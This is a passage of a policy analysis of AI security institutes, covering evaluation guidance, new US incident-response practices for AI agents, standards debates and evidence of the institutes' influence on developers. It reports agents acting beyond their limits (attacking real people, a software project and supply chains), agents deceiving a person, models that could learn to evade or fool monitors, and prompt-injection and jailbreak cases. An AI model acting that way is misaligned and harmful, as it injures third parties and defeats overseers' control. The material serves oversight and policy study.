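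The network advises evaluators to begin with the decision the test should inform and to define exactly what they are measuring. They should then look for existing tests that fit. A test is useless for comparing the best models if all of them get nearly full marks, and a high score may mean only that the questions were in a model's training data. Next, evaluators should plan the whole procedure, run it, keep records and look for errors.

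Every model has to be scored the same way, but the prompts can sometimes differ. If the aim is to measure each model's best performance, a prompt that suits only one of them gives an unfair result. The network calls bringing out a model's full ability "capability elicitation". Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, while too much adjustment to one set of questions can make it look stronger.

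Evaluators should also check automatic grading against human judgement on a sample of answers, because grading errors can distort comparisons between models. Suppose a grading model accepts 95% of correct answers but also 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right 20% of the time will score 35% (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2), and one that is right 60% of the time will score 65%. The measured gap between them is 30 points instead of 40, because the errors add 15 points to the weaker model's score and only 5 to the stronger model's.

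This advice is useful but leaves out most of the security testing that the institutes do. The network excludes red teaming, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much AI helps human users. The advice also doesn't cover building new tests or interpreting results, as the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* states in its summary. An adviser testing the estate agents' AI agent could use the advice on scoring and records, some of which the network expects to apply to agents too, but would have to look elsewhere for how to attack the agent.

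The gap reflects how little the members have settled. When they met in San Diego in December 2025, they agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems and not only models. But the AI Security Institute wrote in its account of the meeting that there was no settled best practice for doing so. Three members have since published their own views on open questions, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises.

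Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) takes up the question from San Diego. It advises evaluators to use realistic test environments and representative data, and to score both the result and how the system reached it. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. France's INESIA recommends that evaluators with little time or money ask which results would change a decision, then run light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

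The network's guidance builds mainly on the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, which NIST could still change. The American centre therefore had considerable influence on the network's text. The members plan to address agents next.

### UK AISI's proposals for developers

On 12 October, UK AISI set out a plan for the companies that train the most capable models. According to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. Risks also now appear while a company is still developing a model, so a test just before release can come too late.

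The institute identifies the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent and invites developers and others to work on them. Besides testing other people's models, it recently had to tighten its own security after its agents targeted real people in July. The plan follows the prime minister's promise at the United Nations on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely.

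UK AISI says it wants to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", not to impose requirements. A developer can adopt the practices, but nobody can certify that it has met a standard that does not yet exist, and a deployer should not accept such a claim from a supplier.

The UK AI Security Institute's later *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, shows why the institute is moving in steps. It covers monitorability, which is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitoring can catch mistakes and unauthorised actions before they do harm, but many of the techniques are new, researchers do not understand their limits well, and some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. A standard that required every company to rely on one of these techniques might be out of date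 before most companies had installed it.

### Ten practices for incidents with agents

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that go beyond their limits during training or testing. The US centre wrote them with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices draw on the US centre's experience of testing models and on NIST's existing guidance, and a task group of NIST's industry consortium gave feedback.

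The project began with President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for the government to include AI in its incident response plans. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the workshop, describes the plan's two instructions to NIST, one for the laboratory and one for the centre. The two parts of NIST therefore shared the preparatory work, although the centre led on the ten practices.

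The agencies define a new kind of event, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed it to take and that undermines its operator's rules or security measures. The rules can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to limit the agent's task or keep people in control. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

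The definition includes implicit rules, so an action can count even if no written instruction prohibited it. In UK AISI's July tests, the agents' written instructions didn't tell them to leave third parties alone, but the attack on a real software project would still count under this definition. However, people can disagree about what was implied, especially after an incident, when an operator has a reason to claim there was an implicit rule and a developer has a reason to deny it.

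The National Law Review explains that the agencies also treat an action as instructed when an attacker causes it through prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor. The definition therefore covers unsanctioned action but not hijacking.

| Event | How the agencies' definition treats it |
|---|---|
| An agent told to move only internal meetings cancels a client's | A control incident, if the consequences are significant |
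| An invoice with a hidden line makes an agent forward bank emails | Not a control incident, because an attacker instructed it |
| An agent tries to send money without permission, and a filter stops it | Probably a near-miss |
| An agent summarises a report badly | Neither, because it broke no limit |

In the first hours after an alert, the company may not know which row applies. An agent that sent a file to a stranger may have followed a hidden instruction or acted on its own, and someone has to read the logs to find out which. It makes sense to take the same first steps in both cases and classify the event later.

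The practices themselves follow the course of an incident:

- **Prepare.** Give agents only the access they need, use machines that staff can discard after each run, and allow connections only to approved addresses. Staff should expect agents to find any mistake in the setup. Senior leaders should accept the risk before a run begins.
- **Detect.** Define what each agent may do, watch its actions and its network traffic, and keep the logs where it cannot change them. Testers should also attack the monitors, since an agent's output could be designed to fool them.
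- **Respond.** Save the evidence, stop the agent, pause similar ones and cancel any passwords or tokens it has used. People should verify the main facts, and any AI model that helps them should come from a different family.
- **Recover.** Rebuild from known good copies and check that the new controls would have stopped the incident, for example by replaying it.
- **Report.** Tell those affected, including outsiders whose systems the agent merely passed through, then the government and, where appropriate, the public.

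One recommendation, which applies only to developers, is to avoid responding to an incident during training with a fix that teaches the model to hide the behaviour. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model may learn either to obey the rule or to avoid the monitor. Both would reduce the number of alerts.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also advise operators to use AI systems to attack their own controls only if an action outside the task could not harm critical systems. Several testers had learned this from experience by the end of summer 2026.

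### What a deployer can take from the practices

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. They add that the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents. Deployers have to determine which practices they can carry out.

The estate agents could use many of these measures. They can restrict the AI agent's permissions, keep a log that cannot be altered, cancel the agent's login and replay an incident before switching it back on. The fictitious property in their files serves as what the agencies call a canary, a planted item that reveals when an agent has accessed something it should not. They should also record the actions their system blocked, because these show what the agent was trying to do.

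They cannot save a copy of the model, because it runs on the developer's servers, and they may not be able to see its reasoning. If they want that evidence after an incident, the contract must require the supplier to keep it and hand it over. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the NIST workshop also saw a need for stronger contract terms on notifying customers and on each vendor's duties. The participants noted that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to many connected services.

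TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the practices from the point of view of companies attacked by other people's agents. By the author's count, about half of the incidents that leading developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. None of these victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so they were not the intended readers of the practices.

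The author's two more specific objections are that prompt injection falls outside the definition and that the list of things to monitor leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. A security vendor has an interest in finding gaps, but the second objection is strong for deployers. When the agent runs on a supplier's servers, the customer's best independent evidence is often the record in its own mail, calendar and login systems. The agencies do recommend cancelling stolen or misused credentials, but someone has to notice the problem first.

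The first objection partly concerns how the work is divided. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guidance on incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible Part A on cyber security incidents involving AI, where hijacking would naturally fit, and a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Together, these parts would give deployers one set of guidance for events whose cause they do not yet know. Until then, deployers have to combine the ten practices with ordinary incident guidance.

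The timing of notifications is another weak point. The same TechRadar article cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach in Australia that OpenAI reported to the Australian government after 84 days. The agencies want organisations to inform the public "as early as feasible", which allows long delays, but a contract can set a deadline in hours.

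### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

The ten practices are expressly not legal advice, but a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, who belongs to a task force in NIST's consortium, expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. The new definitions may also appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and court cases. No court has yet tested this prediction, but it is plausible because a court deciding whether a company was careless will look for a description of careful practice, and there are few others for agents.

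RAND, an American research organisation, has described more direct ways to make AI security standards effective. A government could enforce them against developers of high-risk models, or make compliance a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify companies that comply. RAND also considers self-regulation, with the government supplying intelligence and technical help. The current American arrangements are closest to self-regulation, but the government could move towards requiring compliance from federal suppliers without new powers over the whole market.

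The European Union already connects outside evaluation to a law. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

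NAAIMES notes that the code requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result is sound within the test and does not come from a flaw in its design), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the same result). These are general scientific principles, not methods from a particular institute. In this case, the visible borrowing is by the institutes, which cite the European code in their own guidance.

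California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they take account of national and international standards. The law does not require outside testing or prescribe a method. It could still increase the influence of guidance from NIST or UK AISI, because if a developer ignores a widely accepted standard, its published framework will show the omission.

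In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, AP reported. These provisions identify who should check a company, but an auditor would still need a method for deciding whether an agent is secure.

| | Outside checks | Testing method |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories agree to them, with exceptions | Conditions for quality, no fixed test |
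| California's SB 53 | Developers must describe their use of them | None prescribed |
| White House accord | Signatories promise an outside auditor | None in the main commitments |

Britain may also soon legislate on AI incidents. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The American definitions appeared four days later and could help with the drafting. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She warned that the duty to report might fall only on victims, such as operators of essential services. A hospital can describe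 the damage from an attack, but it usually cannot explain why another company's agent carried it out.

### The dispute over early standards

People who want standards written soon point out that companies already use agents and that some agents have caused harm. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a growing consensus across countries that current evaluations fall short and that the gap must be closed promptly. Buyers also need a common reference, because without one every supplier can choose its own test and report the result that suits it.

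*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, goes further by proposing binding federal standards. A regulator would set them with advice from industry, government specialists and independent researchers. The standards could be raised over time but never lowered, which is meant to stop companies from lobbying to weaken them after public attention has moved on. States could pass stricter laws. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

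The opposing argument is that the methods are too immature to standardize. In March 2025 the director of UK AISI said that people should not expect mature standards for the AI then in use while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). Older standards support this argument. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), formal standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose AI, and their publishers update them less often than developers update their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies.

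Even ordinary guidance can be slow to change. NIST published the second revision of its incident guidance in 2012 and the third in 2025 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). With a similar gap, a 2026 document on agents would stay in use until 2039.

The US centre's first hijacking test shows how a standard based on known attacks could fail. If a regulator in late 2024 had required agents to keep the success rate of known attacks below 15%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed with 11%, although new attacks hijacked it 81% of the time a few weeks later. The supplier could have shown customers the pass, and developers would have had a reason to keep training their models against the old attacks.

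ARI's rule against lowering standards would make such a mistake harder to correct. A regulator that switched to the better attacks would have to either keep the 15% limit, which perhaps no model could meet, or allow a higher rate, which would look like a weaker standard even though the test was harder. It might therefore keep the old test.

This is a good argument against fixed tests and pass marks, but a much weaker one against other requirements. Duties to test a system before deployment, limit its permissions, keep logs and report serious incidents do not depend on which attack works best this year. The British code and EN 304 223 consist largely of such duties, so they are less likely to become obsolete than a benchmark. Their weakness is that a company can comply with very little effort.

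Standards could reduce that problem by requiring companies to disclose how they tested. A supplier would have to state the model version, the filters in use, who wrote the attacks, how many attempts they made and what counted as success. Testers already know how to record these details, and the list would stay useful as attacks changed. A buyer could then see, for example, that one supplier's "no successful attacks" came from 3,000 attempts with new attacks and another's from 30 with old ones. Regulators would not have to decide how many attempts are enough.

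## Have the institutes changed industry practice and standards?

The institutes have found flaws, released tools and written guidance, but companies might have made many of the same improvements without them. Any account of the institutes' influence is partly an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had not existed.

For example, OpenAI would probably have learned of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent eventually, even without the US centre. If somebody else would have found them four months later, and honest researchers were four times as likely as criminals to find them first, then the centre saved users four months of exposure and a one-in-five chance that criminals would find the flaws first. That benefit is worthwhile, but smaller than the full value of the repair.

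The evidence can be sorted into five grades, according to what changed.

| Grade | What counts | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A flaw fixed | A developer repairs a weakness that an institute reported | A count of successful attacks |
| 2. A tool adopted | An organisation runs its own tests with an institute's tool | Publication of the tool |
| 3. A developer's policy changed | A company changes its rules on testing, safeguards or release because of a finding | A mention of the institute in a company report |
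| 4. A formal standard shaped | An institute's proposal or result changes the text | Wording that resembles an institute's advice |
| 5. A deployer's behaviour changed | A company buys, tests or restricts AI differently | Awareness of the advice |

A developer can repair a flaw within a day of hearing about it, but a change in deployers' behaviour may take years, and by then new laws, incidents or customers' demands could have produced the same result. A higher grade does not always mean a bigger benefit, because one repair can protect every customer of a model at once, while a supplier may be able to meet a new standard without changing anything.

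### Flaws fixed

The best evidence of change is that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described specific weaknesses that government testers reported and the repairs that followed. NIST and UK AISI have confirmed the collaborations. The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) makes the broader claim that developers use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

The institutes evidently added something to the existing testing, because they found flaws in systems that other people were already attacking. OpenAI alone reported more than 5,000 hours of other testing. The main argument against crediting the institutes is that the developers' own staff, paid testers or bounty hunters would have found the same flaws soon afterwards. Nobody knows how long the flaws would have lasted without the institutes.

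The totals that officials and commentators cite are harder to interpret than the individual cases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying "dozens of vulnerabilities" before models were released and refer readers to the science department's annual report for 2025–26. The performance section of that report says that UK AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, but doesn't say how many vulnerabilities it found (DSIT, 2026). The number of models tested measures how much work the institute did, and a test that finds nothing counts as much as one that prevents serious harm.

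*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by UK AISI's director at the time, gives a much larger figure of 62,000 vulnerabilities from the agent contest with Gray Swan. This figure counts successful attacks rather than separate weaknesses. If 500 participants each succeeded 20 times with the same trick, they would add 10,000 to the count, though a developer might stop all of those attacks with one fix. It would be more useful to report the number of separate flaws at each level of severity, the share that developers fixed, and how long the fixes took.

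### Tools adopted

UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, is the best-documented example of a tool that others have adopted. Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI models, dropped its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, according to UK AISI. It now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR has built its own cloud evaluation platform on Inspect, and one of its technical staff called the software "absolutely central" to its work. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, and other government institutes use it.

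Apollo's case is unusually informative because Apollo already had working software of its own and would still have tested models without Inspect. Apollo said that some of Inspect's features, such as secure environments for running agents, would have taken it months to build. Inspect therefore mostly saved Apollo time, and perhaps made its tests easier for others to repeat.

UK AISI chose which satisfied users to quote, but the code is public, so outsiders can check much of its claim about Inspect. The permanent secretary of DSIT called Inspect "an international reference point for AI evaluations", and UK AISI says both companies and researchers use it. But the two users it quotes, Apollo and METR, are specialist evaluators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, write only that Inspect "could become" the established standard for assurance firms and AI laboratories. There is good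 evidence that Inspect has changed how outside evaluators work, but much less that it has changed how developers or deployers work.

In autumn 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from a research agreement it had announced with the US centre in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with either good or harmful work. Scale ran them on about 30 frontier models and found that models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The questions are kept private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the benchmark more useful to government testers, but developers cannot simply add it to their own tests. Scale was the source for the story, which reports no change to any model.

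Publishing a benchmark is weak evidence that anyone uses it. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but did not know whether any developer had adopted it. The interviewees who worked in industry said their companies relied on internal red teaming, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five interviews are very few, and the benchmarks concerned subjects such as bias and mental health. But the same uncertainty probably applies to security benchmarks, because their makers also have no automatic way to learn who uses them.

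### Policies and system cards

Many leading developers publish a safety policy that explains which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The institutes did not originate these policies. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September, two months before the UK and the United States founded their institutes.

Governments did help the practice spread. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published policies, so at least eight of the twenty had not. However, the summit was a diplomatic event, and its effect is not the same as that of an institute's tests.

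All twelve policies in METR's comparison describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but only seven include a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities when testing it. UK AISI and the US centre have put a lot of work into that problem, so their influence could show up in whether companies add this commitment. If more companies added it after an institute had published on the problem or tested their models, the institute could have influenced them, but so could the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53, both of which METR cites as relevant rules.

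It is hard to separate the reasons Anthropic created its reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks. The channel came after both the 2025 advice from UK AISI and the NCSC and the US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5. The advice may have influenced the channel's design, but the suspension better explains its timing.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, give more direct evidence. The GPT-5.6 system card records UK AISI's cyber jailbreaks and OpenAI's repairs, which is good evidence that OpenAI fixed flaws. It does not show that OpenAI changed its policy, because the company launched the model even though UK AISI expected further testing to find similar attacks.

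UK AISI makes no recommendations on release, so OpenAI did not defy it by going ahead. But the case shows that a worrying result does not necessarily delay a product. The case of GPT-6 Astra is less clear. UK AISI tested the model before launch, and OpenAI began releasing it in early September 2026. UK AISI published its findings on the model's unsanctioned supply-chain attacks on 28 September, but the publication date does not show when OpenAI saw the results.

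Anthropic provides the clearest case of a developer changing course. It restructured its safeguards after a universal jailbreak instead of just blocking that one attack. However, the public account of the change is Anthropic's own, and the company may already have been planning a redesign.

A system card's mention of institute testing would be stronger evidence if the developer reported what the institute found, described what it changed as a result, and let the institute test the system again. Without the description of changes and the retest, readers can tell that a test took place but not whether it made a difference.

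### Formal standards

The AI Security Institute says it aims to turn its findings into standards and bring developers and deployers together around them, but that statement is not evidence that any standard has changed.

The most obvious standard to examine is EN 304 223, the European Standard that grew out of Britain's code of practice. Its origins are better evidence of influence by DSIT, which led the work on the code, and the NCSC than by a testing institute. UK AISI was part of DSIT, though, so its staff could easily have advised colleagues informally.

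The evidence that the institutes have influenced guidance is stronger, because the US centre is publicly known to have contributed to the network's advice for evaluators and to the ten practices for incidents involving agents. But the advice for evaluators is mainly evidence of influence on other institutes, and neither document is a formal standard.

Similar wording in a formal standard would not prove that an institute influenced it. For example, many organisations recommend limiting an agent's permissions, and the principle of least privilege is decades older than the institutes. The best evidence would be a drafting record showing that an institute proposed a clause, explained which test result led to it, and persuaded the committee to adopt it. Listing an institute among the contributors would be weaker evidence, because a contributor may have made only minor corrections.

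### Deployers' behaviour

The best available figures on deployers come from surveys, none of which isolates the institutes' effect. The World Economic Forum's survey recorded a large rise within a year in the share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools. The institutes published some of their best-known work during that time, but AI use was also spreading quickly. Official figures in DSIT's annual report show that the share of British businesses using AI rose from 16% in January 2025 to 25% in January 2026. Companies often begin checking a technology when they adopt it, whether or not a government institute has tested it.

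The new users also make it harder to compare security over time. In January 2026, 44% of large British firms used AI, compared with 24% of the smallest. If many small firms with weak security begin using AI, average security among users can fall even as every existing user's security improves.

The institutes probably reach few deployers directly, since hardly any businesses in DSIT's survey named even the NCSC as a source of advice. They could still reach deployers through consultants, suppliers and insurers. To show this, researchers would have to ask companies what they had changed and where the idea came from.

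### Who evaluates the institutes?

UK AISI's performance is hard to judge from the government's own indicators. DSIT reports on it under an outcome called "technology you can trust", which has a single indicator, the percentage of adults who say they have recently come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. The number of flaws UK AISI finds could double or halve without affecting this percentage, which was 66% in the summer of 2025, slightly below the year before.

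Most outside assessments don't examine whether the institutes have changed industry practice or standards. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, published *DSIT overview 2024-25* in 2025. The report covers the whole department, gives artificial intelligence one page, and draws partly on the department's own annual report. The Business and Trade Committee was still trying to arrange a meeting with UK AISI in September 2026. METR's review of the July incident covers what went wrong in one set of tests.

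The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of advanced AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries did fairly well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for such things as reporting incidents and near misses. The report rates whether arrangements exist and does not measure what they have changed. It is also not a detached view of AI security institutes, because one of its two leaders heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Chinese technology companies contributed.

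None of these assessments compares what developers did with what they would have done without the institutes. The academic work closest to the subject, by Brundage and colleagues, examines outside testing of AI companies in general. They explain that when developers give testers confidential access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also strongly influence a test's timing and scope and what the testers may publish.

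UK AISI has added to the difficulty. At the end of 2025, it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. There are good security reasons for this, but the public sees only a selection of cases, and developers have influenced which ones.

Published cases can overstate how often developers fix the flaws that institutes report, because a company has obvious reasons to talk about the flaws it has repaired and keep quiet about the rest. Suppose an institute reports 100 flaws and developers fix 60. If developers agree to publish 90% of the fixed flaws and 10% of the others, the public sees 54 fixed flaws and four unfixed ones, so developers appear to have fixed 93% of the flaws instead of 60%. The real rates are unknown.

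### How much do the institutes matter?

People who think the institutes have been effective can point to repairs that both the institutes and the companies confirm, and to software that other organisations chose to use. Sceptics answer that both sides benefit from reporting successful cooperation, which makes the company look responsible and gives the institute something to show ministers. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than an independent check, but a wish to look good does not easily explain the detail in their accounts. Anthropic described weaknesses in its own filters that competitors and attackers could read about, and OpenAI admitted that a hijacked agent could have exposed its customers.

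Sceptics also say that the institutes affect too few companies. Nearly all the detailed public evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the twelve developers on METR's list. The usual reply is that these two supply many deployers, who all benefit when a developer repairs its model's safeguards. But such a repair does not secure the permissions and tools that each deployer sets up.

Another objection is that developers can ignore the institutes, which have no power to compel them. Supporters reply that developers have kept cooperating for years without being forced to, and that they may be more open with a body that can't fine them. Both points are fair, but voluntary cooperation works best for flaws that are cheap to fix. There is less reason to expect a developer to delay a profitable launch voluntarily. Institutes apply pressure mainly by publishing, which the US centre has largely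 stopped doing.

Incidents and competition probably did more than the institutes to cause some of the changes of 2026. In August, UK AISI disclosed that agents had deceived a real person, and developers then promised changes to outside testing. But the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the disclosure came only days after Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted that their own models were behind cyber security incidents. Some commentators wondered whether those admissions were a publicity stunt to show off the models' power. The companies' own incidents may have been enough to make developers more cautious, even without UK AISI's disclosure.

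Supporters can reply that an institute helps a company learn the right lesson from an incident. After its incident, UK AISI ran a controlled study of whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real, which a company in a hurry to restore its service might not have done. Anthropic's detailed response to the results shows that the study got the company's attention, but it is too soon to say whether the company will train its next model differently as a result.

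The sceptics are right that the institutes have not been shown to change industry practice in general. But the institutes have had some effect, because some of the repairs began after government testers reported flaws that other testing had missed.

### Comparisons that could isolate the effect

Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by comparing developers, models or safeguards that an institute influenced with ones that it did not influence but that are otherwise as similar as possible.

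| Comparison | Sign of an effect | Confounders |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with and without testing agreements | Those with agreements improve faster | Richer or more careful companies may be likelier to sign |
| Harms the institute tested and harms it did not, at one developer | Safeguards improve more for the tested harms | The developer may care more about those harms anyway |
| Policy texts before and after a test | New wording deals with the specific finding | New laws, incidents, copying from competitors |
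| Models the institute could test before release and models it could not | Untested models have more flaws at launch | Few models, other testers, differences between models |

The first comparison shows why a before-and-after test is not enough: developers might have improved without agreements. Suppose an expert needs one hour to jailbreak the systems of developers with agreements, and six hours two years later. Over the same period, the time needed to jailbreak the systems of developers without agreements rises fourfold, from half an hour to two hours. If the first group's time would also have risen fourfold without agreements, it would have reached four hours, so the agreements added only two of the five extra hours.

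Even the two-hour figure might be too high or too low. Developers that sign agreements may also hire more security staff, which would make the agreements look more effective than they are. But developers without agreements can read UK AISI's published advice, and if it helps them, the comparison understates the institute's influence. An independent team should measure both groups with the same public access, since UK AISI's testers know some developers' systems much better than others.

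UK AISI's existing results cannot replace the second comparison. Its testers found that one system's safeguards were much stronger against biological misuse than against other harmful requests. UK AISI has worked intensively with developers on biological misuse, and that work could explain part of the difference. But developers would probably have protected this area best even without its help, because the danger is especially great and the requests are easier to block.

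To trace the institutes' influence on policy texts, researchers could start with METR's December 2025 comparison and use the dates of UK AISI's posts to see when each finding became public. They could take a specific idea from a finding, such as giving agents internet access only when a test needs it, and look for the first policy that includes it. If the idea appears in a developer's policy soon after the institute's post, and not in the EU code or an earlier company policy, the institute is more likely to be the source. Interviews with the people who wrote the policy could then confirm this or rule it out.

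The White House's request in September 2026 created a rough version of the fourth comparison. UK AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 for diplomatic reasons, which makes it less likely that the model was excluded because it was unusually safe or dangerous. But one model is too few for a conclusion, and American testers may have found the flaws that UK AISI would have reported. An institute could get better evidence by choosing at random which of several safeguard prototypes to attack first. Another team would then compare all the prototypes before the institute attacked the rest. This would delay some tests by a few days without withholding a known flaw from anyone.

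The cheapest check uses records that developers already have. When several teams test one system, the developer can see which flaws only the institute found. Suppose the institute reports 12 flaws and the other testers report 20, with four on both lists. Eight of the institute's 12 flaws were then its own discoveries. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws the system has in total:

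12 × 20 / 4 = 60

The two groups found 28 separate flaws between them, so about 32 would remain. The formula assumes that the groups worked independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. In practice, both groups find the easy ones first, so the true total is probably higher. OpenAI ran three other testing campaigns on the safeguards that UK AISI tested, so it may already have the records needed for this calculation. It could publish the numbers without describing any attacks.
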